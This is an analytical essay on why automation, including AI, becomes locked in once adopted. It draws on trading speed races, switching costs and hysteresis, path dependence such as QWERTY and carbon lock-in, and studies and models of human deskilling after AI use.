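Each of the 100 largest stocks had 537 races a day on average, roughly one a minute. The winner's most common lead over the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume. If other stock markets are similar, races are worth about 5 billion dollars a year in total, an estimate extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange.

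A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin, so a trading firm that required a human to approve each cancellation would lose almost every race. But a slower firm can still stay in business. The six most active firms won 82% of the races and did about 80% of the buying and selling against out-of-date offers, but other participants had posted 58% of those offers. Slower firms can cover what they lose by quoting slightly worse prices, and investors pay the difference. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

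### Taking the value out of speed

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrived during each interval, find the single price at which supply meets demand, and carry out the trades at that price. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), orders at the clearing price share the available quantity in proportion to their size, so traders gain nothing by submitting orders earlier in the interval.

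In the S&P example, the seller would usually have time to cancel. If it did not, its rivals would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards 100.05. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, or about one time in 10,000. Speed would therefore lose most of its value. But ending the race between machines would not be enough to return operational control to people, because a tenth of a second is still too short for them to act and software would go on making the decisions.

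A drawback of batch auctions is that they make every trader wait, including those for whom waiting is expensive (*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, 2026).

Exchanges have been slow to change. All 13 US stock exchanges still used continuous trading in 2020, according to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020), and *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that the major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions. Exchanges have a reason to keep continuous trading, because they sell the fastest firms data feeds and space beside their computers. One US exchange, IEX, does delay all incoming orders, by 350 millionths of a second.

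Europe has gone further, with several trading venues running periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after the EU capped trading in "dark" venues, which do not display orders in advance. In April 2026 the EU's markets regulator reported that continuous trading on open order books had declined between 2022 and 2025, while batch auctions and some other forms of trading had grown. Some traders have therefore moved away from the race without a law banning it, though the cap on dark trading, one of the alternatives, seems to have helped.

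### What allows a firm to wait

Some customers will pay more to deal with a person. If they pay an extra 0.2 for a task in the five-firm example, the saving from automation falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and each firm automates 43% of its tasks. Legal liability also reduces the saving. If a firm also expects to pay 0.2 in damages for each automated task, its rate falls to 23%. The first effect requires that customers can tell whether a person did the work, and the second that injured people can trace the harm to the firm.

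Regulation is strongest where all the competitors are in one jurisdiction. A national rule that a qualified person must sign every prescription binds every pharmacy in the country, and patients cannot easily buy from pharmacies abroad. A similar rule for software development would send customers to foreign suppliers.

Market power lets a firm wait, because the firm can survive earning less than it might, but it doesn't give the firm a reason to wait. The monopolist in Falk and Tsoukalas's example still automates 35% of tasks. PJM, a US grid operator, handed most of the work of dispatch to software even though it has no rival running the same grid. Competition cannot explain that handover, or those in public agencies with no competitors.

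### Are firms that use AI displacing those that do not?

Most US firms were not yet using AI at the start of 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% used it in at least one part of the business, based on a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. Firms' expectations implied that the share would rise to 22% within six months. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, it was already 50% to 60%. Even among firms that used AI, 57% used it in no more than three business functions.

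Four in five firms were operating without AI at the time of that survey, so going without it cannot have been quickly putting firms out of business. But they may not have faced much competition from AI users yet. A rival that uses AI only to write sales emails puts little pressure on other firms, and AI agents have become far more capable since the survey.

Effects on jobs were small too. In the survey behind NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), about 90% of firms said AI had not changed their employment over the previous three years. Falk and Tsoukalas say their trap would show up as falling profits together with mass layoffs, especially in industries with many small firms. Layoffs on that scale had not happened when they wrote.

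Comparing AI users with non-users is hard because the firms that adopt AI were already doing better. According to Forkast, a study by Ramp, a corporate card provider, found that heavy users were typically larger and faster-growing than their peers, and more likely to have venture capital funding. If such firms gain customers after adopting AI, they might have gained them anyway. The study found no significant change in headcount among light users.

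Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, studied whole industries and measured AI adoption by the share of job advertisements that listed AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, market concentration rose more in industries where AI hiring grew more. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in AI hiring was associated with a rise of about 30% in a standard index of concentration. Between 2019 and 2025, this link almost disappeared.

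This is weak evidence against displacement because concentration, which measures how far large firms dominate an industry, can stay flat while users of AI take sales from non-users of the same size. The study is also labeled an incomplete draft and covers fewer than 90 industries. Another result bears more directly on the pressure to adopt. In both periods, the gap between prices and costs widened more in industries where AI hiring grew more. If AI caused this, the firms using it kept part of their savings as profit instead of cutting prices further, which leaves their rivals more room to wait.

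Firooz and colleagues explain the change between the two periods with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms can afford it first and gain market share. As AI becomes cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win back some of that share. In their calibration, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. The United States has already passed that level, so they expect concentration to fall. That would help small firms that adopt AI, but firms that never adopt it would presumably lose market share in both phases, first to large competitors and then to small ones as well.

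## Why do automated systems stay after the case for them has weakened?

An organisation that automated its work because software was cheaper may keep the software for the same reason. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models an organisation that gives each task to whichever human or AI system can do it at the lowest cost, including a charge for risk. For AI, that charge covers errors, legal exposure and reputational damage. If a caseworker costs 9 per claim plus 1 for risk, and the software costs 2 plus 7 for risk, the software gets the work because its total is 9 and the caseworker's is 10.

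Work never returns to people if the software's total cost never rises, the cost of people stays the same and switching is free. In that case the software stays because it is efficient, not because of inertia. Banerjee and Singh call this outcome the irreversibility of automation, but nothing in the model prevents a return. If a court ruling raised the software's risk charge from 7 to 9, the software would cost 11 and the caseworkers would get all the claims back at once. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that the irreversibility "is not absolute", and that better-skilled workers, riskier AI or new regulation could undo it. They also list switching costs, which is odd, since those would normally help to keep the software in place.

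An extension of the model suggests why the AI's lead might grow. Both sides can invest in lowering their costs, people through training and AI through better engineering, and the investment helps most when the two are closely matched. A small improvement does about five times as much for a person with an even chance of getting the task as for a person with a 5% chance. An organisation therefore has little reason to train people for work that a machine already does far more cheaply. The irreversibility result assumes that people remain available at the same cost indefinitely. If their skills fade, returning the work to them would be harder than the result implies.

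### A range in which nothing changes

Inertia arises when switching costs money. Suppose a firm can automate a department for 20 million, but going back would cost 40 million because it would have to recruit and train people and rebuild the old procedures. If capital costs the firm 10% a year, automating is worthwhile when software would permanently save more than 2 million a year compared with manual work, while reverting is worthwhile only when it would permanently save more than 4 million a year. Between those two points, the firm keeps whichever system it has.

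Whether a firm uses automation therefore depends on its history as well as its current costs. Suppose automating would save a firm 1 million a year, which is too little for it to give up manual work. Wages rise, the saving reaches 3 million, and the firm automates. Then wages fall and the saving returns to 1 million. The firm would not automate for that amount now, but it has no reason to go back to manual work. It would keep the software even if the saving became a loss of 3 million. Economists call this *hysteresis*, an effect that persists after its cause is gone. A second firm with the same costs, whose saving never rose above 1.9 million, would still be doing the work by hand.

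A supplier can exploit this by raising its price. While the software saves the firm 3 million a year, the supplier could charge almost 7 million more a year before the firm would prefer to go back to manual work. Rival suppliers are the main protection, because the firm can threaten to switch to one of them long before it could credibly threaten to return to manual work.

Switching costs favour whatever is already in place. Before a machine is installed, they slow the handover, and the firm in this example does not automate even though doing so could save it 1.9 million a year. Only after installation do they discourage a return to human control. In this example that effect is stronger, because going back costs twice as much as automating did.

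Uncertainty widens the range of prices over which a firm neither enters nor leaves a market. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm whose product's price moves unpredictably. Because waiting has option value, the firm enters only at a higher price than the interest on its entry cost would justify, and leaves only at a lower price than the interest on its exit cost would justify. The gap between the two prices is significant even when the costs of entering and leaving are small.

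If the firm with the automated department is certain to lose 5 million a year, it should revert, since paying 40 million would end losses worth 50 million in total. Now suppose that after one more year the annual loss will settle permanently at either 1 million or 9 million, with equal probability. The average is still 5 million, but the firm should now wait. It would lose 5 million during the year and then revert only if the loss settled at 9 million. The expected cost of waiting is about 27 million in today's money, compared with 40 million for reverting now.

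| Millions per year | Saving or loss certain to last | Saving or loss settles 4 higher or 4 lower after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates if the saving exceeds | 2 | 5.3 |
| The firm reverts if the loss exceeds | 4 | 7.3 |

This single year of uncertainty more than doubles the width of the range, from 6 million to 12.7 million.

Dixit (1992) notes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that real firms stay in business for long periods while losing money on their operations. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the losses alone whether an organisation that keeps a disappointing system is trapped or sensibly waiting.

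Research projects can show the opposite pattern. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled one with unpredictable results and found that the firm tends to abandon it quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while expected profits are still positive. If AI pilots resemble research projects, organisations may drop them much more readily than systems that already do the daily work.

### When other people's choices matter

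The firm with the automated department could decide alone, but the value of a technology often depends on how many others use it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may choose either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers use it. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, the remaining drivers choose it too. The winning side may not be the better one, and a small reward for switching would persuade nobody.

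Arthur's main model, made famous by his 1989 article, has two technologies, A and B. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each adoption makes that technology more valuable to later adopters, for instance because its makers learn from use. Economists call this *increasing returns to adoption*.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example in *Path Dependence*. At the start, people who prefer A get 10 from A and 8 from B, and people who prefer B get the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value. Personal preference is therefore worth 2, or twenty adoptions, and once A is more than twenty adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats A's lead as a random walk, which moves up or down by one with each new adopter and always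 eventually reaches a point after which everyone chooses the same technology. With Puffert's numbers, this takes roughly 400 adopters on average, and a technology that happens to get ten ahead has about a 75% chance of taking the whole market.

In that version neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also described a case in which all adopters are alike and the worse technology wins. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first adopter takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. Each adopter makes the best choice available at the time, but after a hundred adoptions they have received 1,495 in total, compared with the 1,885 they would have received if they had all taken B.

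Arthur's model applies most directly to the choice between two automated systems, and so to how hard it becomes to switch suppliers. It also applies to manual work, to the extent that such work depends on others doing it too. An agency that processes claims by hand needs training courses, temporary staff who know the job and forms that a person can read, and all of these become scarcer as other agencies automate. But Arthur assumed that adopters can neither wait nor change their minds later, so his model exaggerates how much a lead in adoption determines which option prevails.

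A technical choice can outlast the equipment it was made for. More than half of the world's railway routes use a track width of 4 feet 8½ inches. According to Puffert, the engineer George Stephenson simply carried it over from horse-drawn coal wagons near Newcastle, and most engineers since have favoured something wider. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but the width persists because railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones. A benefits agency faces a similar problem if it renews its database one year and its payment system another. Each new component has to work with the decision software already in place, so starting afresh is never cheap.

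In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem for governments that is now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from the roads.

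In Arthur's second case, the cost of a correction can rise quickly. If a supplier wants to establish B before either technology has any users, it has to pay the first customer 6 to choose B and each later customer a little less. After twenty customers, the payments total 63 and people choose B without being paid. If the supplier starts after ninety customers have adopted A, the next customer would get 19 from A and only 4 from B, and the payments total about 380. The early correction costs about a sixth as much, but the supplier has to know how good B will be before anyone has used it.

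The dilemma is a tendency, and leaded petrol is an exception to both halves of it. Doctors warned in the 1920s that it would poison people, so governments knew something of the harm while the technology was new, but they did not act. They got rid of it decades later, even though the whole car industry depended on it by then.

### Routines, habits and interests

Organisations also resist change for reasons other than cost. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that this resistance is a by-product of the routines that make organisations reliable and accountable. Customers, courts and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. This requires an organisation to work in much the same way every day, which makes it hard to change. Organisations that try to change their core structure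 or technology become less reliable and, for a time, face a higher risk of failure, much as new organisations do.

Hannan and Freeman's argument fits an agency that has run on software for ten years. Its staff know how to handle the cases the software flags, and its auditors know which records to ask for. Removing the software would make the agency unreliable for a while in return for a later improvement. But the argument depends on unreliable organisations closing, and public agencies seldom close, so it probably explains inertia in firms better than inertia in government.

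Individuals show a similar preference for what they already have, even when changing costs almost nothing. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked some people to imagine inheriting a large sum of money and to choose among several investments. They told others that much of the inheritance was already in one of those investments, and that the taxes and fees for moving it would be insignificant. People tended to choose an investment more often when much of the money was already in it.

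The participants were mostly students making hypothetical choices, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the pattern in real decisions. When Harvard University offered its employees new health plans, recently hired employees chose them more often than longer-serving colleagues did. Part of that difference may reflect switching costs, since a new plan can mean a new doctor. Like switching costs, status quo bias favors manual work before a handover and the software afterward.

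People also gain reasons to keep a system once it is in place. Suppose a software contract is worth 20 million a year to the supplier and costs ten million taxpayers 2 each. The supplier will spend money to defend the contract, but each taxpayer loses too little to spend time opposing it. Removing the system would also force the officials who approved it to admit a mistake, and the staff who run it might lose their jobs. Officials will take the blame for any disruption if they remove a system that more or less works, but they will probably never have to explain keeping it. Even PJM's uncontroversial price correction took more than a year, and a change with a well-funded opponent could take far longer.

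### Carbon lock-in

Infrastructure, rules and interests can each make the others harder to change. Gregory Unruh coined the term *carbon lock-in* in 1999 to explain why industrial economies kept burning fossil fuels even though cleaner and apparently worthwhile alternatives existed.

When a coal plant is built to run for forty years, a railway is laid to bring the coal and a power line to carry the electricity away. The regulator sets prices that let the owner recover its investment over that period, and writes reliability rules that suit such plants. The plant employs people and pays local taxes, so its workers and the nearby town want it to stay open. Households buy appliances and choose where to live assuming that power will be cheap and constant.

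Now suppose wind power becomes cheaper after fifteen years. The plant has already been paid for, so wind power has to cost less than running the plant, not just less than building a new one. The regulator hesitates to change the reliability rules until enough wind farms exist, and investors hesitate to build wind farms until the rules change. Any politician who tries to break the deadlock meets opposition from the plant's owner, its workers and the town. A government could deal with any one of these obstacles, but each makes the others harder to remove.

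PJM's dispatch software has similar supports in the control room, the tariff and the companies that trade on its prices.

Carbon lock-in can be broken. Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the country's last coal plant closed in 2024. The government had made coal more expensive by taxing carbon, gas plants were already available, and wind power was growing quickly. But Britain replaced coal with other sources of power rather than accepting less reliable electricity. This is like switching suppliers of an automated system, so it is little evidence of how hard a full return to human control would be.

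### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that lock-in does much harm. In 1995 they accepted that chance can decide between equally good options, and that people may regret a choice whose drawbacks they could not have foreseen or which would now cost too much to undo. But they thought people were very unlikely to stay for long with a worse option when switching to a better one was worth the cost, because somebody could make money by organising the change. According to Puffert, they said nobody had ever demonstrated such a case.

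Their argument works well against Arthur's second case. The supplier that spends 63 on its first twenty customers can charge the next eighty for the advantage of B over A, up to 948 in total. A supplier with foresight would therefore move the market to B and make a profit. The supplier that starts after ninety people have adopted A spends about 380 and can recover only about 370 from its first hundred customers, so it might not try. Liebowitz and Margolis would reply that by then a switch is no longer worth its cost, and that keeping A has become the efficient choice. By the same reasoning, the firm that loses 3 million a year on its automated department is choosing efficiently when it keeps the department.

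The dispute has centred on the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it became the standard largely because the first schools and manuals for eight-finger touch typing happened to teach it. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. David thought that the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s was better and that it failed because QWERTY was already established.

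Liebowitz and Margolis showed in 1990 that the experiments favouring the Dvorak keyboard were dubious. They cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage over QWERTY at 2% to 6% at most. Even at 4%, a typist who lost a month's work to retraining would need about two years to make it up, so keeping QWERTY looks reasonable. They were less successful in explaining why QWERTY won. They suggested that rival keyboard makers could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. QWERTY is therefore a fairly good example of a lasting accident, though not of a very harmful one.

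Defenders of the lock-in theory have replied that avoidable waste was never their main concern. Puffert argues that foresight is typically too imperfect for anyone to have steered towards the better outcome in time. Lock-in also determines who profits, even when it doesn't change the total. Coordination is another difficulty. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* notes that keeping an old technology can be an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing alone even though everyone would be better off if they all changed.

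Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy is also much weaker when the better option is human work. It relies on a company that owns the better technology, subsidises its first users and collects the profits later. Nobody owns the manual processing of benefit claims. A staffing agency might campaign for it, but if the agency paid for the training and the redesigned offices, its competitors could then supply the caseworkers. Claimants also cannot go elsewhere for a human decision, and the people a bad system harms are often not the ones who decide whether to keep it. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is strongest where several suppliers compete for customers who can leave, so it applies better to switches between suppliers than to full returns to human work.

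### Counting the cost of lock-in beforehand

A government that expected lock-in could account for its cost before automating. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, models a planner who does this when choosing what share of the economy's tasks to automate. The planner subtracts a lock-in cost, which grows with each additional task automated, from total output. The planner stops when automating one more task would add as much to that cost as to output.

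Suppose that automating the first task adds 1 to output, that this gain falls steadily to zero by the last task, and that the lock-in cost per task rises steadily from zero to 0.5. A planner who ignored lock-in would automate every task. A planner who counted it would stop at two-thirds of the tasks, giving up a ninth of the gain in output but avoiding more than half of the lock-in cost.

In Tritsaris's model, too, stronger lock-in leads to less automation and lower output, with a larger share of that output going to workers. Automation falls only if the gains from automating shrink fast enough from one task to the next. Tritsaris assumed the size of the lock-in cost and did not measure it. The model also compares a planner who counts lock-in with one who does not, so it does not show that firms left to themselves automate too much. A firm has reason to consider what going back would cost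 it, and would ignore only the costs that fall on others.

Another side effect of automation, the data it produces, can justify automating faster than the market does. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data from automating one task improve later automation, and a planner accounts for this when investing. If tasks cannot easily substitute for one another, the planner puts more capital than the market would into tasks with little data, which speeds up automation in simulations. If tasks are easy to substitute, the planner is expected to automate more slowly than the market. A planner who considered both data and lock-in could therefore automate faster or slower than the market, depending on the cost of lock-in, which neither model estimates.

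## Do people keep the skills they would need to take over again?

To judge how hard lock-in would be to reverse, a planner has to estimate how much of the old work people could still do. *Deskilling* is the loss of ability that follows when people stop practising a task. If it is fast and permanent, a full return to human control becomes harder every year, and a planned manual fallback may not work. If people can regain the skill quickly, the remaining difficulty is mostly in restoring offices, equipment and rules.

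*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators in process industries whose job had shrunk to watching an automatic controller and taking over when it failed. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots in both directions. After years of watching, an experienced operator may have lost this skill. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary operation did. An operator who is out of practice may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction.

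People who take over also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over immediately from a failed automatic controller doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely intervene. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. At one plant she knew of, the night-shift operators ran the process by hand whenever no manager was there. Her paper is mainly an argument and has little data on how fast skills fade, but some of the best data on this now come from colonoscopy.

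### Doctors who found fewer growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors continued to do examinations both with and without it. In roughly the three months before it was installed, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did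 without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Doctors with that much experience are unlikely to have forgotten a fifth of their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused when it was off. If so, they had lost attention more than skill. That would make it easier to take back control, because people can probably recover their attention faster than they can relearn a skill.

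AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people on their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The largest falls came at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those centres had just had a lucky few months. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

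Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's researchers, also worked on a trial in Norway that was better designed to measure lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

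| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before receiving it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors' unassisted work got worse while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI.

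The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during their roughly two years in the trial, which could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their unassisted work. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, but the experience doctors gained over those three years could also have masked a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, from September,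 calls the colonoscopy evidence inconsistent. The explanation that best fits all three studies is a temporary lapse in attention while doctors are regularly using AI.

### Pilots, students and programmers

In 2014 Stephen Casner, Jonathan Schooler and two colleagues published a study of sixteen airline pilots flying a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

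Bainbridge had expected both manual skill and judgement to fade. The pilots' manual skills seem to have held up better than their judgement, which is worrying for benefits offices and control rooms, where nearly all the work is judgement. But the study included only sixteen pilots, and the researchers had no earlier measurements of them, so they could not say how much skill anyone had lost.

For students, the problem is that they never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The plain version raised marks during practice by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without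 AI. Students who had used the tutor version largely avoided that loss.

The same underlying model therefore harmed the students or did them almost no harm, depending on whether it left them something to work out. The experiment lasted only four 90-minute sessions and did not follow the students for years.

Some programmers do not want to work without AI, even when they are paid to. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, pays experienced open-source developers to work on tasks they choose and randomly decides whether they may use AI on each one. In a new round that began in August 2025, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were leaving some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another finished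 none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off, but it thinks the main reason more developers declined was that they expected more from AI.

This shows that developers are unwilling to work without AI, not that they are unable to. On the tasks they did submit, AI saved the ten returning developers an estimated 18% of their time and the 47 new ones 4%, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. If the developers had forgotten how to program, AI would have saved them far more time. But the experiment could not detect a small loss of skill, because the time saved grows both when AI gets faster and when people get slower without it. Unwillingness alone can also obstruct a return to manual programming, because programmers who could still do the work might resign instead.

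### How a small difference in delegation can decide the outcome

Experiments lasting a few months cannot show the long-term effects of these habits. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models these effects for a person who faces many similar tasks and gives some of them to an AI. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. The delegation level, p, is the share of tasks the person gives to the AI. The AI's skill, θa, stays fixed.

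The first equation describes how skill changes over time:

change in θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning, which is faster when people do more of the tasks themselves and when they have more left to learn. The second represents forgetting, which grows with delegation, and Δ sets its strength. The factor in front of the brackets keeps skill between 0 and 1.

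The second equation describes how delegation changes:

change in p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)²]

The two squares measure how far the person and the AI fall short of perfect work. Delegation rises when the person falls further short than the AI, and falls in the opposite case. The constant κ sets how quickly habits adjust. The person looks only at who does the better work today and ignores the effect of delegating on future skill.

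There are two stable outcomes. The person ends up either with perfect skill and no delegation, or with no skill and total delegation. Which one it is depends on the starting levels of skill and delegation, and a curve separates the starting points that lead to each. The curve passes through the point where the person is exactly as good as the AI and delegates this share of tasks:

p = (1 − θa)/(1 − (1 − Δ)θa)

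A person who always delegated exactly this share would stay as skilled as the AI, and so would have no reason to delegate more or less. If they delegate slightly more, their skill falls below the AI's, which gives them a reason to delegate even more and leaves them with less practice.

With Δ equal to 2, the dividing level is 1/3 when the AI's skill is 0.5, and 1/9 when it is 0.8. A person whose skill matches the AI's can therefore delegate up to a third of the work in the first case and still end up fully skilled, but only a ninth in the second, or about four and a half hours of a forty-hour week. The limit is lower for people less skilled than the AI.

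Suppose somebody with a skill of 0.5 starts by delegating a fifth of the work. This person ends up with perfect skill if they use the weaker AI and no skill if they use the stronger one. Even with the stronger AI, skill rises at first because the person still does four-fifths of the tasks, but delegation keeps growing until they practice too little to sustain their skill. A manager who tested this person early on would see an improvement. If an employer held delegation at a fifth permanently, skill would settle at two-thirds however good the AI was, so the collapse comes from letting people delegate more whenever the AI does better.

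The model is biased against delegation because it assumes that anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any AI with a skill below 1. This may be reasonable for school mathematics, but not for work that AI already does better than people could with any amount of practice. The model also assumes that people learn nothing from the AI's answers. When Huang and Vishnoi let them learn, the bad outcome improves but does not vanish. If people learn from an AI of skill 0.8 at half the rate at which they forget, total delegation leaves them with a skill of about 0.27. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a guide to qualitative behaviour, and they use invented data to show how to fit it.

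### Does the skill come back when the AI goes?

In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, skill climbs back towards 1 from any level above zero once delegation is zero. Reaching 0.8 takes a little over twice as long from 0.01 as from 0.5. The loss of skill is therefore temporary in this model, provided that somebody takes the AI away.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are more pessimistic. Their equations also combine learning, forgetting and a tendency to delegate to whichever side is better, but they add pressure to do what others do and a small allowance for relearning a skill from nothing. They simulate 100 people with AI at different capability levels, where level 1 means the AI matches an expert.

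| AI capability | Average human capability in the long run |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the simulations, human capability falls most steeply when the AI's capability is about 0.85. This threshold lies between about 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. It arises because random variation among the simulated people pushes some of them across the dividing line between keeping their skills and losing them. Without that variation, full human skill remains a stable outcome of the equations for any AI capability below 1.

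In Park and colleagues' equation, people who have lost all capability can recover it without AI, but slowly. Climbing from no capability to 0.8 takes just over four times as long as climbing from 0.5 to 0.8, which could be longer than a government is willing to wait. This is less dramatic than Park and colleagues' own description. They call the dependence practically irreversible and write that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

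Only in the model by Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, can a loss outlast the AI for good. It applies to firms and research teams as well as to single workers. Adaptive capacity, z, is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and it changes as follows:

change in z = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here s is the amount of exploration, such as diagnosing faults and trying alternatives, and η and ρ are the rates at which capacity grows and decays. AI that supplies ready answers reduces s. The crucial assumption is that γ is greater than 1, so that existing capacity helps build more. A team that still has mentors and working routines gains more from an hour of exploration than one that has lost them.

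In Battu's illustrative case, exploration is 0.85 without AI and 0.25 with the heaviest use of it. Capacity cannot survive for long if exploration stays below 0.5. If the firm then stops using the AI and exploration returns to 0.85, capacity recovers only if more than about 5% of the maximum is left. The trap is small with these numbers, since a firm that had kept 10% would escape it. If exploration returns only to 0.6, perhaps because the firm redesigned its jobs around the AI, the threshold rises to about 21% and the same firm would not recover.

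Battu assumes these increasing returns and does not measure them. If γ were below 1, capacity would recover smoothly after the AI was removed. Battu also allows for AI that encourages exploration, and more AI of that kind builds capacity. Bastani's tutor version may be an example.

| | Cause of the loss | After the AI is withdrawn | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Vishnoi | People delegate more while the AI does better work | Skill always recovers | Illustrative values and invented data |
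| Park and colleagues | The same, plus social pressure | Skill recovers very slowly | Published studies in four fields, and school test scores |
| Battu | AI replaces exploration | Capacity never recovers from below a threshold | Illustrative values |

### How good is the evidence for a threshold?

Of the three, only Park and colleagues fit their model to real data, and the fit is much weaker than it looks. For each of four fields, they calculate a rate of forgetting by dividing one reported loss by the time it took. The Polish doctors' fall of 21% over 12 weeks gives 2% a week. Any model of steady decline with one adjustable rate fits a single measurement perfectly, so, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, the fit doesn't test the model. The Norwegian doctors as a group went from 29.7% before AI to 30.0% after it, which by the same method gives a forgetting rate slightly below zero. The method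 also assumes that people delegated everything, but the Polish doctors used AI in only about half of their examinations after it arrived.

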